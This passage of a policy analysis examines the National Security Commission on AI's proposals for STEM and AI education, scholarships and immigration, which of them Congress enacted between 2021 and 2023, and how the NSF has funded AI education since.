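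Congress also barred federal officials from controlling the curriculum, in nearly the same words that it later used for the Department of Education.

The commissioners wrote that the act helped the country win the space race, sped up innovation, greatly increased the number of Americans with degrees, and supplied mathematics and science teachers for the schools of the baby boom. As evidence they cited the rise in college enrollment from 3.6 million in 1960 to 7.5 million in 1970. By itself, that rise is weak evidence of the act's effect, because the large generation born after 1945 reached college age in the same decade. Some students who borrowed in 1959 were presumably working as engineers by the 1969 moon landing, but the commissioners did not estimate how many.

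Flattau, Bracken and colleagues (2005) assessed the act more carefully in *The National Defense Education Act of 1958*, a study for the White House science office. They examined four of its ten major provisions, including the loans, equipment money and fellowships, and concluded that these contributed to "general upward trends" while they were in force. They also found that the act enabled students from a wider range of incomes to attend and finish college. This is decent evidence that federal money for students widens access, but much weaker evidence for the claim about the space race.

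The commissioners also wrote in the blueprint that the 1958 money went toward "decreasing student loans", when the act created them. Clyburn, in The Hill's *Now is the time for a new National Defense Education Act*, correctly called the act the beginning of the federal student loan program. This affects the comparison with NDEA II, because a loan fund gets most of its money back and can lend it again, whereas the Commission proposed to give the money away.

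### What the second act would have contained

NDEA II has five parts. Congress would fund four of them, and the fifth was a task for the Department of Education.

The commissioners wanted more money for after-school programs in STEM and AI. They argued that the school day leaves too little time, since American elementary pupils get an average of 20 minutes of science and 60 minutes of mathematics a day. They also wanted more summer programs, because many pupils forget over the summer what they have learned. For both, they wanted Congress to favor joint funding applications from a school district and a community group or other outside partner that would share the cost.

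Money for teachers would cover recruitment, retention and training. The commissioners cited research finding that teachers have two to three times the effect of other school factors, such as leadership, and that existing STEM training for them is sporadic and ineffective. Districts would train teachers in AI concepts and course design, with preference for training that counts toward renewing a teaching certificate. That preference makes sense because teachers must complete continuing education anyway and are more likely to choose an AI course if it counts. Section 5401 of the Initiative Act had left out this kind of training two months earlier.

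The NSF would create 25,000 undergraduate scholarships, 5,000 PhD fellowships and 500 postdoctoral positions (research jobs for recent PhD graduates) over five years. The blueprint cites a 2019 Council on Foreign Relations report for this proposal. The awards would cover all STEM fields. The commissioners explained that few universities offered an undergraduate AI major, and that STEM scholarships would have to serve until more did. They attached no service obligation to the awards, unlike in their plans for the Digital Service Academy and the civilian reserve.

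The Department of Education would add elements of computational thinking and statistics to student testing. The commissioners reasoned that schools teach what pupils need to pass exams, so new test content would lead to new lessons. They also complained that the country had no comprehensive way to measure these skills. But they had state tests in mind, which the department does not write. It would have had to persuade the states or offer them money, the kind of incentive that provoked the outcry over the Common Core.

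The Commission promised somewhat more in *The Talent Competition*, its summary of chapter 10, than the blueprint contains. It said NDEA II would include "reskilling programs" for adults and target under-resourced school districts. None of the blueprint's five parts is a reskilling program. The blueprint's preference for joint applications could even hurt a poor rural district that has no university, company or large charity nearby to apply with. Clyburn's article in The Hill lists the same five parts and presents each as a remedy for unequal access to good STEM teaching, but the blueprint has no rule directing the money to the pupils with the least access.

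### The $7.2 billion

The Commission gave cost figures only for the NSF awards, not for the after-school programs, summer programs or teacher training, so the total cost of NDEA II is unknown.

The commissioners put the total cost of the awards at $7.2 billion over five years. They set a stipend of $40,000 a year for undergraduates and $70,000 for graduate students, and a note to the blueprint gives an estimate of $175,000 a year for each postdoctoral researcher. The total can be calculated from these figures.

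| Award | Number | Cost per person per year | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate scholarships | 25,000 | $40,000 | $5.00 billion |
| PhD fellowships | 5,000 | $70,000 | $1.75 billion |
| Postdoctoral positions | 500 | $175,000 | $0.44 billion |
| Total | 30,500 | | $7.19 billion |

The match with the published figure shows that the Commission's staff assumed the NSF would support all 25,000 undergraduates in each of the five years, although a bachelor's degree normally takes four. If the NSF had instead admitted 5,000 new students a year and supported each for four years, undergraduate stipends would have cost about $2.8 billion in the first five years, not $5 billion.

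More importantly, the total covers only the stipends. Under the blueprint, recipients should also receive "full tuition and room and board". If these came to $20,000 a year for each of the 30,000 students (a modest figure chosen for illustration), they would add $3 billion and bring the total to about $10.2 billion. Perhaps the staff expected universities to waive these charges or meant the stipend to cover them, but neither is in the blueprint.

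Even the lower figure is about one and a half times the $4.8 billion that Congress had just authorized in section 5401 for all of the NSF's AI research and education over five years. Unlike that sum, it would have gone entirely to students and young researchers. It also approaches the cost of the whole 1958 act, which *How to Restore America's Dominance in Technology* (Bassler and Schramm, 2022) puts at about $9 billion in 2022 dollars.

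The commissioners wanted the generous graduate stipend to persuade American students to choose research over going straight to a company. They cited a study of NSF graduate fellowships by the economist Richard Freeman and colleagues, which found that higher stipends raise the number and quality of applicants. They offered no such evidence for the $40,000 undergraduate stipend, which accounts for about 70 percent of the cost. Many of the undergraduates would have studied a STEM subject without it, and a smaller award to more students might have changed more decisions. Bassler and Schramm, who also wanted a new NDEA, instead proposed interest-free loans for undergraduates, which are closer to the 1958 model.

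### Required statistics and computer science

The Commission addressed one education proposal to state legislatures because Congress could not carry it out. It wanted each state to require statistics in middle school and computer science principles in high school. The commissioners argued that many basic ideas in AI are "applied statistics in disguise", and that neither statistics nor computer science is enough on its own.

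For instance, a pupil who has learned about samples can see why a program trained on photographs from one city might fail in another. A pupil who has also learned some programming can build a small version of the program and watch it fail. A thirteen-year-old or a sixteen-year-old can learn both lessons. But the blueprint's description of statistics also includes hypothesis testing, decision analysis and causality, which many students first meet at university. The commissioners did not say how much of this belonged in middle school.

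In 2020 only 47 percent of American high schools offered any computer science, according to the count by Code.org and its partners that the commissioners used. A computer science requirement would therefore have obliged more than half of high schools to add a new course, and many of them had no one to teach it. The money for teachers in NDEA II might have helped, but the commissioners did not link the two proposals or suggest a deadline for states.

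A state that adds a required course has to take time from something else. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, shares the Commission's worry about China, but its May 2026 report *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 4* argues that states should cut their course mandates sharply instead of adding to them, so that pupils can follow their interests. The report also calls for four times as many specialized STEM high schools. Its example is Maryland, where graduation already requires four years each of English and mathematics, three each of science and social studies, two of a foreign language, and one each of fine arts and technology.

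The disagreement is partly about the purpose of school AI education. Specialized high schools are a better way to find and train future AI researchers, because a required course has to suit even the least interested pupils. Only a required course, however, would reach enough people for most adults to be able to judge the output of AI systems. The Commission had both purposes in mind, but it defended its proposal as preparation for "AI courses, concentrations, and internships", which is an argument about training specialists.

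### Immigration

The commissioners did not expect American schools to supply enough specialists, and more than half of the chapter 10 blueprint concerns immigration. They proposed a National Security Immigration Act. Its boldest provision would give a green card (permanent residence) to every foreign student who earns a STEM doctorate at an accredited American university, has a job offer in a STEM field and passes a security check. These graduates would not count against the annual limits. CSET's *AI Commission: Immigrants Key to America's Tech Competitiveness* cites an estimate of about 10,000 such graduates a year from the National Foundation for American Policy, a research group. The act would also double employment-based green cards, from 140,000 to 280,000 a year. Spouses and children use more than half of these, so doubling the limit would admit fewer than 70,000 additional workers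 a year. Two new visas would cover entrepreneurs and people working on technologies that the NSF would list every three years.

Other proposals needed only new rules or guidance from the immigration agency. The O-1 visa, for people with "extraordinary ability", has no annual limit, but applicants must meet three of eight criteria, such as prizes and publications, that mostly suit academics. The Commission wanted the agency to recognize achievements in industry, since some leading engineers have never published a paper or finished a degree. It also wanted workers on temporary visas to be able to change employers more easily while they waited for a green card. The CSET article cites a forecast that the last Indian-born person in the 2021 queue would receive a green card in 2216.

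The commissioners also saw immigration as a way to slow China down, because each Chinese researcher who stays in the United States is a loss to Chinese laboratories. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wanted to bar Chinese nationals from studying STEM subjects in the United States, to stop them from taking technology home. The Commission accepted that the risk was real but called restrictions "far too blunt a tool", and Schmidt told Congress that Chinese researchers were the leading authors on key AI papers. The Washington Times reported a related point from Gilman Louie, that China could not compete with the best American researchers and planned to apply their discoveries. The Commission's argument is strongest for people who want to stay, since a doctoral student who cannot get a visa takes an American education back to a competitor. The green card proposal addresses that case,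 but not students who always intended to leave.

### Was there a shortage?

The case for spending billions on graduates depends on the country having too few of them. The Commission's main evidence was the Code.org comparison it also used in chapter 6. A note to its chapter 10 summary gives the exact numbers for 2019 as 433,116 open computer science jobs and 71,226 new graduates.

As a rough example of how many of those vacancies job changes alone could explain, suppose that four million people do computing work and each changes employer every four years. Employers then advertise a million jobs a year. If each takes three months to fill, 250,000 are open on any given day, even though employers eventually fill them all. Employers need new graduates only for growth and to replace people who leave the field. The Commission's two figures would show a shortage only if most of the 433,116 jobs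 stayed open for a long time or if wages rose quickly, and the note has no evidence on either point. Other writers have repeated the 71,000 figure, including the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, whose *Starved for Talent* uses it as an example of a "massive talent deficit."

If the commission believed its figures, it should also have asked for a far larger program. Taken literally, the figures imply a gap of about 362,000 people. Even if all 25,000 scholarship holders had studied computer science, and none would have done so otherwise, they would have added only about 5,000 graduates a year, or 1.4 percent of the gap.

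Economists had disputed such claims long before 2021. In a 2015 article in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review*, Yi Xue and Richard Larson concluded that the country had both a STEM crisis and a STEM surplus. Universities had more PhD graduates than academic jobs, while government and some industries lacked people in particular specialties. In his 2014 book *Falling Behind?*, the demographer Michael Teitelbaum argued that alarms about a shortage of scientists had come in waves since the Second World War, each bringing a surge of money and students and then a glut. He counted the response to Sputnik among these waves, which makes the 1958 act a more questionable model than the commissioners acknowledged.

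Whether there is a shortage also depends on which workers are counted. The blueprint puts the STEM share of bachelor's degrees at 35 percent, while Bassler and Schramm put it at 18 percent, probably because they counted fewer fields. Estimates for AI vary much more. A note in the Commission's summary cites one estimate of about 22,000 people worldwide with doctorates who could do AI research, and another of more than 700,000 people skilled in machine learning. A country could have too few doctoral researchers even if it had plenty of people with machine learning skills.

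The evidence of scarcity is stronger for the small group of researchers. The Commission reported that the number of American-born students in AI doctoral programs had not increased since 1990, even though the field had grown enormously. *High-Skilled Immigration* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that most people in the United States with PhD-level AI skills were foreign-born and that immigrants had founded two-thirds of the top AI startups. This evidence supports the 5,000 PhD fellowships and the green cards for doctoral graduates much more than it supports the 25,000 undergraduate scholarships, which would have cost more than twice as much as the fellowships and postdoctoral positions together.

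The commissioners partly conceded the point, writing that investment in STEM education alone "will not be enough" because American schools and universities will lack both the capacity and the quality to supply enough STEM or AI specialists for the foreseeable future. Bassler and Schramm concluded that the government should change immigration rules at once and treat education as the long-term half of the policy. ITIF goes further in its 2026 report, calling the common claim that education and workforce policy matters most for American success "significantly overstated" and giving more weight to incentives for companies to invest.

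### Enrollment and hiring by 2026

Students have since moved in the opposite direction from the one the Commission wanted. On 29 October 2026 the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reported that enrollment in computer and information science had fallen from the previous fall by 12.4 percent at four-year colleges, 12.3 percent at two-year colleges and 10.4 percent in graduate programs. Total enrollment rose by 0.2 percent, and undergraduate enrollment in health subjects grew by 6.2 percent at four-year colleges. The figures are preliminary, and the center will publish final ones in January 2027, but a revision large enough to reverse the declines is unlikely.

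The number of new full-time graduate students in science, engineering and health fell by about 10 percent from 2024 to 2025, according to an NSF survey that Quinn (2026) reported in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*. Total enrollment in those fields fell from about 818,100 to 796,300. Doctoral students stay enrolled for several years, so the smaller entering class will probably keep reducing the total even if admissions recover.

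Weak hiring is one likely reason for the drop in computing. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in figures released in 2025 from 2023 survey data, put unemployment among recent computer science graduates at 6.1 percent, about twice the rate for recent art history graduates. That is hard to reconcile with six open jobs for every graduate, and it suggests that the vacancies the Commission counted were mostly not for beginners. A computing degree had not necessarily become a bad choice, since computer science graduates with jobs were less likely than most graduates to be in work that needs no degree.

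The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists other causes, including the cost of college, new limits on federal loans for graduate students, and uncertainty about what AI will do to technology jobs. The loan limits cannot explain the fall among undergraduates, and cost would affect health students too. That leaves uncertainty about jobs as the most plausible explanation for the undergraduate decline in computing, though enrollment counts alone can't show why students chose differently.

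Timing would have been a problem for NDEA II. If Congress had passed the act in 2021 and the NSF had made its first awards in fall 2022, the first undergraduates on four-year scholarships would have graduated in spring 2026. By then, each would have received $160,000 in stipends to enter a field that other students were leaving.

The decline in computing enrollment may still produce the shortage the Commission described. Students who avoided computing in fall 2026 would have graduated around 2030, and if employers want more specialists by then, they will have fewer graduates to hire. This is the reverse of the cycle Teitelbaum described. A scholarship program that starts when enrollment falls could moderate the cycle, and would do more good than one that starts when enrollment is booming, as it was when the commissioners wrote. But AI systems now do much of the programming that companies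 used to give to junior staff, so employers may not want the same kind of graduate again.

Groups that share the Commission's outlook have kept its proposals and added new ones. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that Schmidt founded after the Commission closed, still asks for more green cards for exceptional talent. Its *Memorandum to President Trump on Talent* also calls for training open to every worker and a national commission on AI and the future of work. The Atlantic Council's *Artificial Intelligence Technology & Innovation* lists adapting the existing workforce as one of three imperatives, alongside homegrown and foreign talent. Adult retraining was the part of NDEA II that the Commission named in its summary but left out of its blueprint.

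## Which of the AI commission's recommendations became law

Between March 2021 and the end of 2023, Congress enacted several of the Commission's ideas about the government's own staff, but not its largest plans for schools, universities and immigration. The enacted provisions are in the NDAAs for fiscal 2022 and 2023, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and a three-page act on training for people who buy technology for civilian agencies. Most are smaller than the proposals they resemble, and the Commission may have had very little influence on a few of them.

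### Six months of persuasion

After the Commission delivered its final report, its executive director said it would spend its last six months working with the White House, Congress and the Pentagon's JAIC on plans to carry out the main recommendations. The commissioners would focus on getting specific proposals into the next NDAA, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.

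The report's appendix included draft legislative language that specified which official must act, by what date, and which existing statute to amend, so that interested members of Congress would not have to work out these details.

The Commission's officials also promoted their biggest ideas in public. At a Brookings Institution event covered by The Well News, they emphasized three: the Digital Service Academy, the civilian reserve and the return of chip manufacturing to the United States. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, called there for support for the Commission's plans. Of the three ideas, only the chip manufacturing proposal later became law on a large scale.

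### Eleven amendments in the House

In early September 2021 the House Armed Services Committee amended its draft of the FY2022 NDAA. Langevin, who chaired the subcommittee on cyber and innovative technologies, and Stefanik won 11 amendments based on the Commission's recommendations. The committee adopted them by voice vote, according to Langevin's statement on Vote Smart, so individual votes were not recorded. Several were in large packages of unrelated items. The cover list of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chairman's Mark En Bloc #3* (2021) includes three of Langevin's AI amendments alongside a Medal of Honor and a report on Taliban finances.

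Four of Langevin's amendments were mainly about people. They called for:

- a short course on emerging technologies for senior civilian leaders
- new or updated federal job categories for digital careers
- a chief digital recruiting officer at the Pentagon
- a GAO review of how the department was building its STEM and AI workforce

The others that Langevin and the press described dealt mostly with strategy, software contracts and computing infrastructure.

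Of the amendments, the GAO amendment refers most directly to the Commission. Its text, in a packet of amendments from the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), cites the final report's finding of an "alarming talent deficit" and mentions a digital service academy as one remedy. It calls only for a briefing by 31 March 2022 and a later report. It did not depend on negotiations with the Senate because it was directive report language, an instruction that a committee prints in its report on a bill. Such instructions are not law, but agencies normally follow them.

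### What the FY2022 NDAA kept

President Biden signed the FY2022 NDAA on 27 December 2021, almost three months after the Commission had closed. The other three workforce amendments all have counterparts in the law, though some are worded differently from the House versions.

The House version of the short course covered only civilians. It required a fifth of senior civilian leaders to pass in the first year and another tenth each year until 80 percent had passed, which would have taken seven years. The Senate's version also covered senior military leaders. The negotiators chose it, according to their explanatory statement in the Congressional Record (2021), and it became section 228. The department had two years to set up the program, and within five years (by 27 December 2026, counting from the signing) the training was to become mandatory for all generals, admirals and senior civilian executives,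 according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022*. This matches the Commission's advice well, since Gilman Louie had argued for training senior officers.

Section 1118 gave OPM 270 days, until late September 2022, to "establish or update one or more" occupational series in software development, software engineering, data science and data management. The Commission had asked for five series, including an AI series that Congress had already ordered in 2020. Because of the phrase "one or more", OPM could arguably comply by revising a single existing series to mention all four fields.

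Section 909, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 909 ("Digital talent recruiting officer")*, requires the Defense Department to appoint a recruiting officer for digital talent. The officer must find out which civilian digital skills the department lacks and recruit people who have them. The officer must also include federal scholarship-for-service programs in recruiting plans and teach human resources staff to use faster hiring methods already allowed by law. The Secretary must provide enough staff and resources, but the section authorizes no money. The requirement expired on 30 September 2025, about three years after the deadline for appointing someone. The Commission had wanted digital talent recruiting offices across the government, but Congress required only one temporary official, at the Pentagon.

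Both chambers also wrote versions of section 226, which requires the department to set goals for its use of AI and ways to measure progress. The version that became law orders a review of skill gaps in software development, software engineering, knowledge management, data science and AI. The Commission wanted new job series in the same five fields, which is fairly strong evidence that the drafters worked from the Commission's text. Robert Work had wanted the goals by the end of September 2021. Under the law, the review was due in June 2022 and the report to Congress up to four months later.

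Section 247 requires the Secretary of Defense to tell Congress whether the department will carry out each of the commission's recommendations that apply to it, and to supply either a plan or a reason for refusing. The House wanted annual reports with no end date, but the final law requires at least one report and one briefing a year for fiscal 2022 and 2023 only. The requirement costs almost nothing and can embarrass a department that has no good reason to refuse, but the Secretary can satisfy it by rejecting every recommendation with a reason.

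The Commission's earlier advice also had some effect. In October 2020 it asked Congress to sustain the Naval Community College, and section 557 formally established the college, with AI and data science among its subjects.

Specialists at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave the law mixed reviews in the collection *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act* (Rasser, Brent, et al., 2021). Megan Lamberth called it a "solid first step" but wanted stronger measures for recruiting talent. Ryan Johnson welcomed the recruiting officer but regretted that there was "little dialogue" about a Digital Service Academy. Martijn Rasser pointed out that the law also created a similar commission on biotechnology. Congress apparently liked the Commission as a model, even where it did not follow its advice.

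### AI scholarships in the CHIPS and Science Act

The Commission recommended an AI scholarship-for-service program in 2020, and a Senate committee approved one that year, but the Initiative Act did not include one. Section 10313(d) of the CHIPS and Science Act, which became law on 9 August 2022, covers AI scholarship for service.

The 2022 version first required the NSF to study whether governments needed such a program and whether it was feasible, and to report to Congress within one year. After submitting the report, the NSF "is authorized to establish" the scholarships. A 2021 Senate bill has a nearly identical sentence with the words "shall establish". The change made starting the program optional for the NSF.

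If the NSF does start the scholarship program, congress.wiki's *Mentoring and professional development* sets out the terms. A scholarship covers tuition and fees for up to three years and adds a stipend, and the student then owes a period of work on AI in government equal to the length of the scholarship. Federal agencies have priority in placing graduates, but work for state, local and tribal governments also counts, as does teaching AI skills in a public school system. That could make the program a small source of AI teachers, like the Noyce scholarships. Part-time students can apply, as can AI professors on sabbatical.

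The subsection does not set a number of scholarships or an amount of funding. In July 2026, almost four years after the act, the NSF announced its first CyberAICorps awards, to 14 universities. MeriTalk describes the program as expanding the older CyberCorps scholarships to prepare students for government work in both AI and cybersecurity.

### Training for the people who buy AI

In July 2021 Senators Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, introduced a bill to teach federal purchasing staff about AI. It passed the Senate that December and the House in September 2022, and Biden signed it on 17 October 2022. The *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022), or AI Training Act, requires the White House budget office to provide a training program within one year, offer it at least annually and update it at least every two years.

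The act applies to program managers, engineers who test systems, logistics staff and cost estimators as well as contracting officers, and agency heads can add others. The course must cover how AI works, how it could benefit the government, its risks to privacy and fair treatment, and how to reduce those risks. For example, a manager at the Department of Agriculture who wants a program to spot crop disease should learn to ask what data the vendor used to train it. The Department of Defense and the agency that maintains nuclear weapons are exempt, probably because they have their own training.

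The act requires the budget office to offer the course and measure participation, but it does not require any employee to attend. It provides no money and expires after ten years.

The act is only loosely connected to the Commission. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Bill Would Require AI Training for Federal Acquisition Professionals* (2021) mentioned the Commission's final report, and the commissioners had listed buyers among the officials who needed to know more about AI. But the act does not name the Commission, and a senator worried about bad software purchases could have proposed it without reading the report.

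### An academy without a campus

The FY2023 NDAA, enacted on 23 December 2022, created a Department of Defense Cyber and Digital Service Academy, which despite its name is a scholarship program for students at existing universities. The commissioners had considered a similar design and rejected it, partly because it would overlap with CyberCorps.

The proposal came from Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117–54* contains her July 2022 version, which limited the scholarships to universities the government had designated centers of excellence in cyber education. Section 1535 of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 1535* (2022), opens the program to other universities. It still reserves at least half the money for universities with programs in subjects covered by an existing Pentagon grant, and at least 5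 percent for two-year degrees.

The scholarship pays all normal educational expenses for up to five years, plus a stipend for room and board. Graduates work for the department for as long as the scholarship lasted. Someone who leaves before completing a year of service owes the full amount. After that, the amount owed falls in proportion to the time served, so a graduate with a four-year scholarship who leaves after three years of service repays a quarter, with interest.

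IEEE-USA InSight, an engineers' association publication, traces the program to a Commission recommendation. The two plans share a name, a free degree and a service obligation. Federal News Network reported that the commissioners also wanted students to intern in federal agencies and technology companies, and the law allows scholarship money to support internships in the department. But graduates under the Commission's plan could have worked in any federal department, and a scholarship cannot provide the "leadership culture" that the commissioners expected from a single institution.

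The scholarship better addresses Stefanik's complaint about speed. The law required the first awards by the fall of 2024, so a student who joined in the third year of college could have started work in 2026, about two years before the academy's first graduates.

The program is much weaker as an AI program because AI and machine learning appear in one of its five groups of eligible subjects, and most of the rest are cyber disciplines. The FY2024 NDAA amended the program in December 2023, and its name in the U.S. Code is now the Department of Defense Cyber Service Academy, without "Digital".

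### The proposals that failed

Congress did not authorize the Digital Service Academy as a separate institution or create the National Reserve Digital Corps. Members proposed a version of the corps called the National Digital Reserve Corps, which the General Services Administration would have run for the whole government. Under the Commission's plan, reservists would have joined the Digital Corps of a particular agency. A House amendment filed with the House Rules Committee in June 2024, more than three years after the Commission's final report, would have established the reserve.

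NDEA II did not become law either. The CHIPS and Science Act contains a few provisions with similar aims. One gives Congress's nonbinding opinion that the NSF should support at least 3,000 new graduate research fellows a year across all its fields. The Commission's plan averaged 1,000 new PhD fellowships a year. Another provision resembles NDEA II but concerns microchips. Under the U.S. Code, the NSF "shall" make awards for microelectronics education at all levels, which can pay for curricula and teacher training. Congress required these awards when it was already subsidizing the industry that would hire the students.

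The National Security Immigration Act also failed, as did a much more modest proposal in section 6446 of the House's FY2022 defense bill, which would have let the Secretary of Defense recommend essential scientists and technical experts for special immigrant status. The Senate had no such provision, and the negotiators dropped it. In their explanation in the Congressional Record, they praised the immigrants who led the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. Almost everyone involved seems to have accepted the Commission's argument about foreign talent, but the negotiators only encouraged the department to find a way to sponsor visas and asked for a briefing on its existing powers by October 2022.

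### How closely the laws match

In the table, "close" means Congress enacted most of what the Commission asked for, and "partial" means it enacted a narrower or weaker version. The table covers laws passed between March 2021 and the end of 2023.

| Recommendation | What Congress enacted | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Teach senior leaders about new technology | Mandatory executive education (FY2022 NDAA, section 228) | Close |
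| Set goals for AI readiness and identify skill gaps | Review and performance measures (FY2022 NDAA, section 226) | Close |
| Sustain the Naval Community College | Formal establishment (FY2022 NDAA, section 557) | Close |
| Create job series in five digital fields | Order to create or update one or more series in four fields (FY2022 NDAA, section 1118) | Close, since Congress had ordered an AI series in 2020 |
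| Open recruiting offices for digital talent | One Pentagon officer until September 2025 (FY2022 NDAA, section 909) | Partial |
| Improve buyers' knowledge of AI | Course for civilian agencies, with no duty to attend (AI Training Act) | Partial |
| Offer AI scholarships for service | Study, then permission to start a program (CHIPS and Science Act) | Partial |
| Build a Digital Service Academy | Scholarships at existing universities, for Pentagon jobs (FY2023 NDAA, section 1535) | Weak |
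| Set up a Digital Corps in each agency | Nothing in these four laws | None |
| Create a civilian digital reserve | Nothing | None |
| Pass NDEA II | No such act; a nonbinding opinion on fellowships | None |
| Pass a National Security Immigration Act | Nothing | None |

A law may closely match a Commission recommendation without having been caused by it. The links are most certain where a provision cites the Commission, but those provisions require the least. Section 247 requires the Pentagon to respond to the Commission's recommendations. Section 7224 of the FY2023 NDAA directs the White House budget office to consider them when it advises agencies on using AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2023*, but the office does not have to act on them.

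The evidence that the job series, the recruiting officer and the executive course came from the Commission is Langevin's statement that the 11 amendments implement its recommendations. Langevin had helped to create the Commission and had an interest in its success, but the provisions follow its proposals closely enough to make his statement believable. The scholarships in the CHIPS and Science Act come from Senate bills that followed the Commission's 2020 advice. The service academy takes its name from the Commission's proposal but has a different design, and the AI Training Act may have no connection to the Commission's recommendations.

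Counts based on summaries will probably be too low. Stanford HAI's two summaries omit the provisions on the recruiting officer and the service academy, perhaps because neither is mainly about AI.

### Why the small defense measures passed

The provisions that passed most easily needed no new money. Members who wanted to spend more on one item in the defense bill usually had to cut another. In the same markup, Langevin offered an amendment to move $20 million from a submarine construction account to training for submarine workers. The Pentagon could assign a recruiting officer or write a report on skill gaps using its ordinary budget, so none of the workforce amendments needed such a cut.

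Lack of money does not fully explain why NDEA II failed. The House Armed Services Committee voted 42 to 17 to add $25 billion to that year's defense budget, according to Federal News Network's *New artificial intelligence initiatives, Buy American increase advancing in House NDAA*. That was more than three times what the Commission wanted to spend on student stipends over five years. But the committee could not give the money to the NSF or to schools, which other committees oversee and other appropriations bills fund. The Commission's strongest House supporters sat on Armed Services, which controlled the defense bill. It had no comparable supporters on the education and judiciary committees, which would have had to take up NDEA II and the immigration act.

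Other committees can get their texts into the NDAA, as the science committee did with the Initiative Act in 2020. The committee's chair and senior Republican had written that act together, and it provided no money. NDEA II would have needed several billion dollars in later spending bills, and part of it depended on states changing their tests. A dispute over immigration could also have delayed the whole defense bill, which gave the negotiators a reason to drop even section 6446.

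Bills could pass outside the NDAA, as the AI Training Act did. It went through both chambers in about fourteen months. The bill was short and cheap, and it had sponsors from both parties.

Congress did pass one very expensive proposal that the Commission had promoted, subsidies for chip factories. A chip shortage during the pandemic had exposed the country's dependence on foreign suppliers, and the House committee's amendments cited that weakness. The shortage of AI skills was harder to see, and its size was disputed. A visible shock had also helped the 1958 education act pass. The nearest equivalent for AI was probably the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, more than a year after the Commission closed, but Congress had still not passed anything like NDEA II by the end of 2023.

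## What the agencies delivered under the 2020 laws

The agencies delivered several of the most important reports, plans and headcounts required by the 2020 laws a year or more late. The NSF has funded a good deal of computing and AI education since 2021, but there is no evidence that it set up some of the programs Congress ordered.

### AI spending at the NSF

Section 5401 authorized amounts starting at $868 million for fiscal 2021. NSF had still not reached that first-year amount by fiscal 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of its fiscal 2026 budget request. The later figures in the table come from NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026).

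| Fiscal year | Authorized for section 5401 | NSF funding for AI | Share of authorized amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1,004.82 million | $635.65 million | 63% |
| 2025 | $1,055.06 million | $965.18 million | 91% |
| 2026 | None | $655.23 million (requested) | |
| 2027 | None | $655.23 million (requested) | |

The NSF's AI funding apparently grew by 52 percent in fiscal 2025, although Congress gave the agency slightly less money overall. The NSF notes that its AI figures may overlap with other topics, so a grant for protein research that uses machine learning could count under both AI and biology. As more scientists use AI, the total can rise without any new money for the field, so the 52 percent figure may overstate the growth.

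The comparison also overstates the NSF's funding relative to the authorized sum, because the agency's AI total includes its share of the AI research institutes. A different section of the Act covers the institutes and authorizes no amount for them. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, puts the NSF's share at $52.3 million in fiscal 2024. Without it, the NSF provided about $583 million, or 58 percent of the authorized sum.

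Only $35 million of the fiscal 2024 total went through the NSF's directorate for STEM education. Divided evenly among the country's school districts, that would be at most $2,500 each. The $35 million is a rough measure of spending on AI teaching, since other parts of the NSF also pay for education, and some of the money probably went to AI tools for teaching other subjects. Across the government, NITRD counted $2,977.5 million in nondefense AI research and development that year, of which only $60.5 million, or 2 percent, was mainly for education and the workforce.

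### Grants for AI teaching

Congress told the NSF to improve AI teaching through its existing programs, and the agency mostly did that. In December 2023 it announced EducateAI, which invited educators to apply to those programs for money to develop AI courses. The closest thing the NSF has to a national program for schools is Computer Science for All, which carries out a 2017 law on computer science education. It covers computing and computational thinking, so projects can include AI but don't have to.

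In fiscal 2025 the program funded 26 new projects in 15 states and the District of Columbia, according to the NSF. The 17 projects that began in fiscal 2022 reached about 1,000 teachers. One project worked with Chicago's school district so that every high school there could offer an advanced course in computer science principles. The NSF rated 16 of the 17 as making satisfactory progress, but it relied on the grantees' own annual reports.

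RTI International, a research organization that the NSF hired, examined the longer-term results of 73 projects funded from 2017 to 2019. At a conservative estimate, they served 11,015 educators and 224,697 students at 838 schools in 550 districts. Those districts make up 3 to 4 percent of the country's total, but the projects were research grants and weren't meant to reach everyone. Grantees from 28 projects said that the courses and materials were still in use after the grant ended. The figures don't measure how much the students learned.

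There is no similar count for AI lessons. The 2017 law required the NSF to develop measures of success for its computer science grants and to report on them. Congress attached no such requirement to the AI education grants in section 5401(e)(1), so it can't easily check how many teachers or pupils they have reached.

The NSF has more recently taken on the Presidential AI Challenge and AI-Ready America. The Challenge is a project competition for K-12 students and educators, and the NSF offers current grantees supplements of up to $25,000 each to support teams. It expects about 100 teams, so the cost would be about $2.5 million if each team had its own $25,000 supplement. AI-Ready America is meant to use some private and charitable money to give individuals, local communities and businesses practical experience with AI.

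### Faculty grants, ethics fellowships and two-year colleges

There is no evidence that the NSF ever opened a competition for the faculty recruitment grants or the technology ethics fellowships. The NSF lists six fellowship, scholarship and postdoctoral programs in its 2027 request, and none is for technology ethics, though a fellowship that had already ended would not appear there. The request also includes $150 million for early-career faculty awards, but these pay for the research and teaching of professors whom universities have already hired, so they don't help a department fill a vacant post.

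The ethics fellowships now look even less likely, because the agency plans to close its directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences in fiscal 2027. Many of the professors Congress had in mind work in those fields. Some grants would move to other parts of the agency if they fit the administration's priorities.

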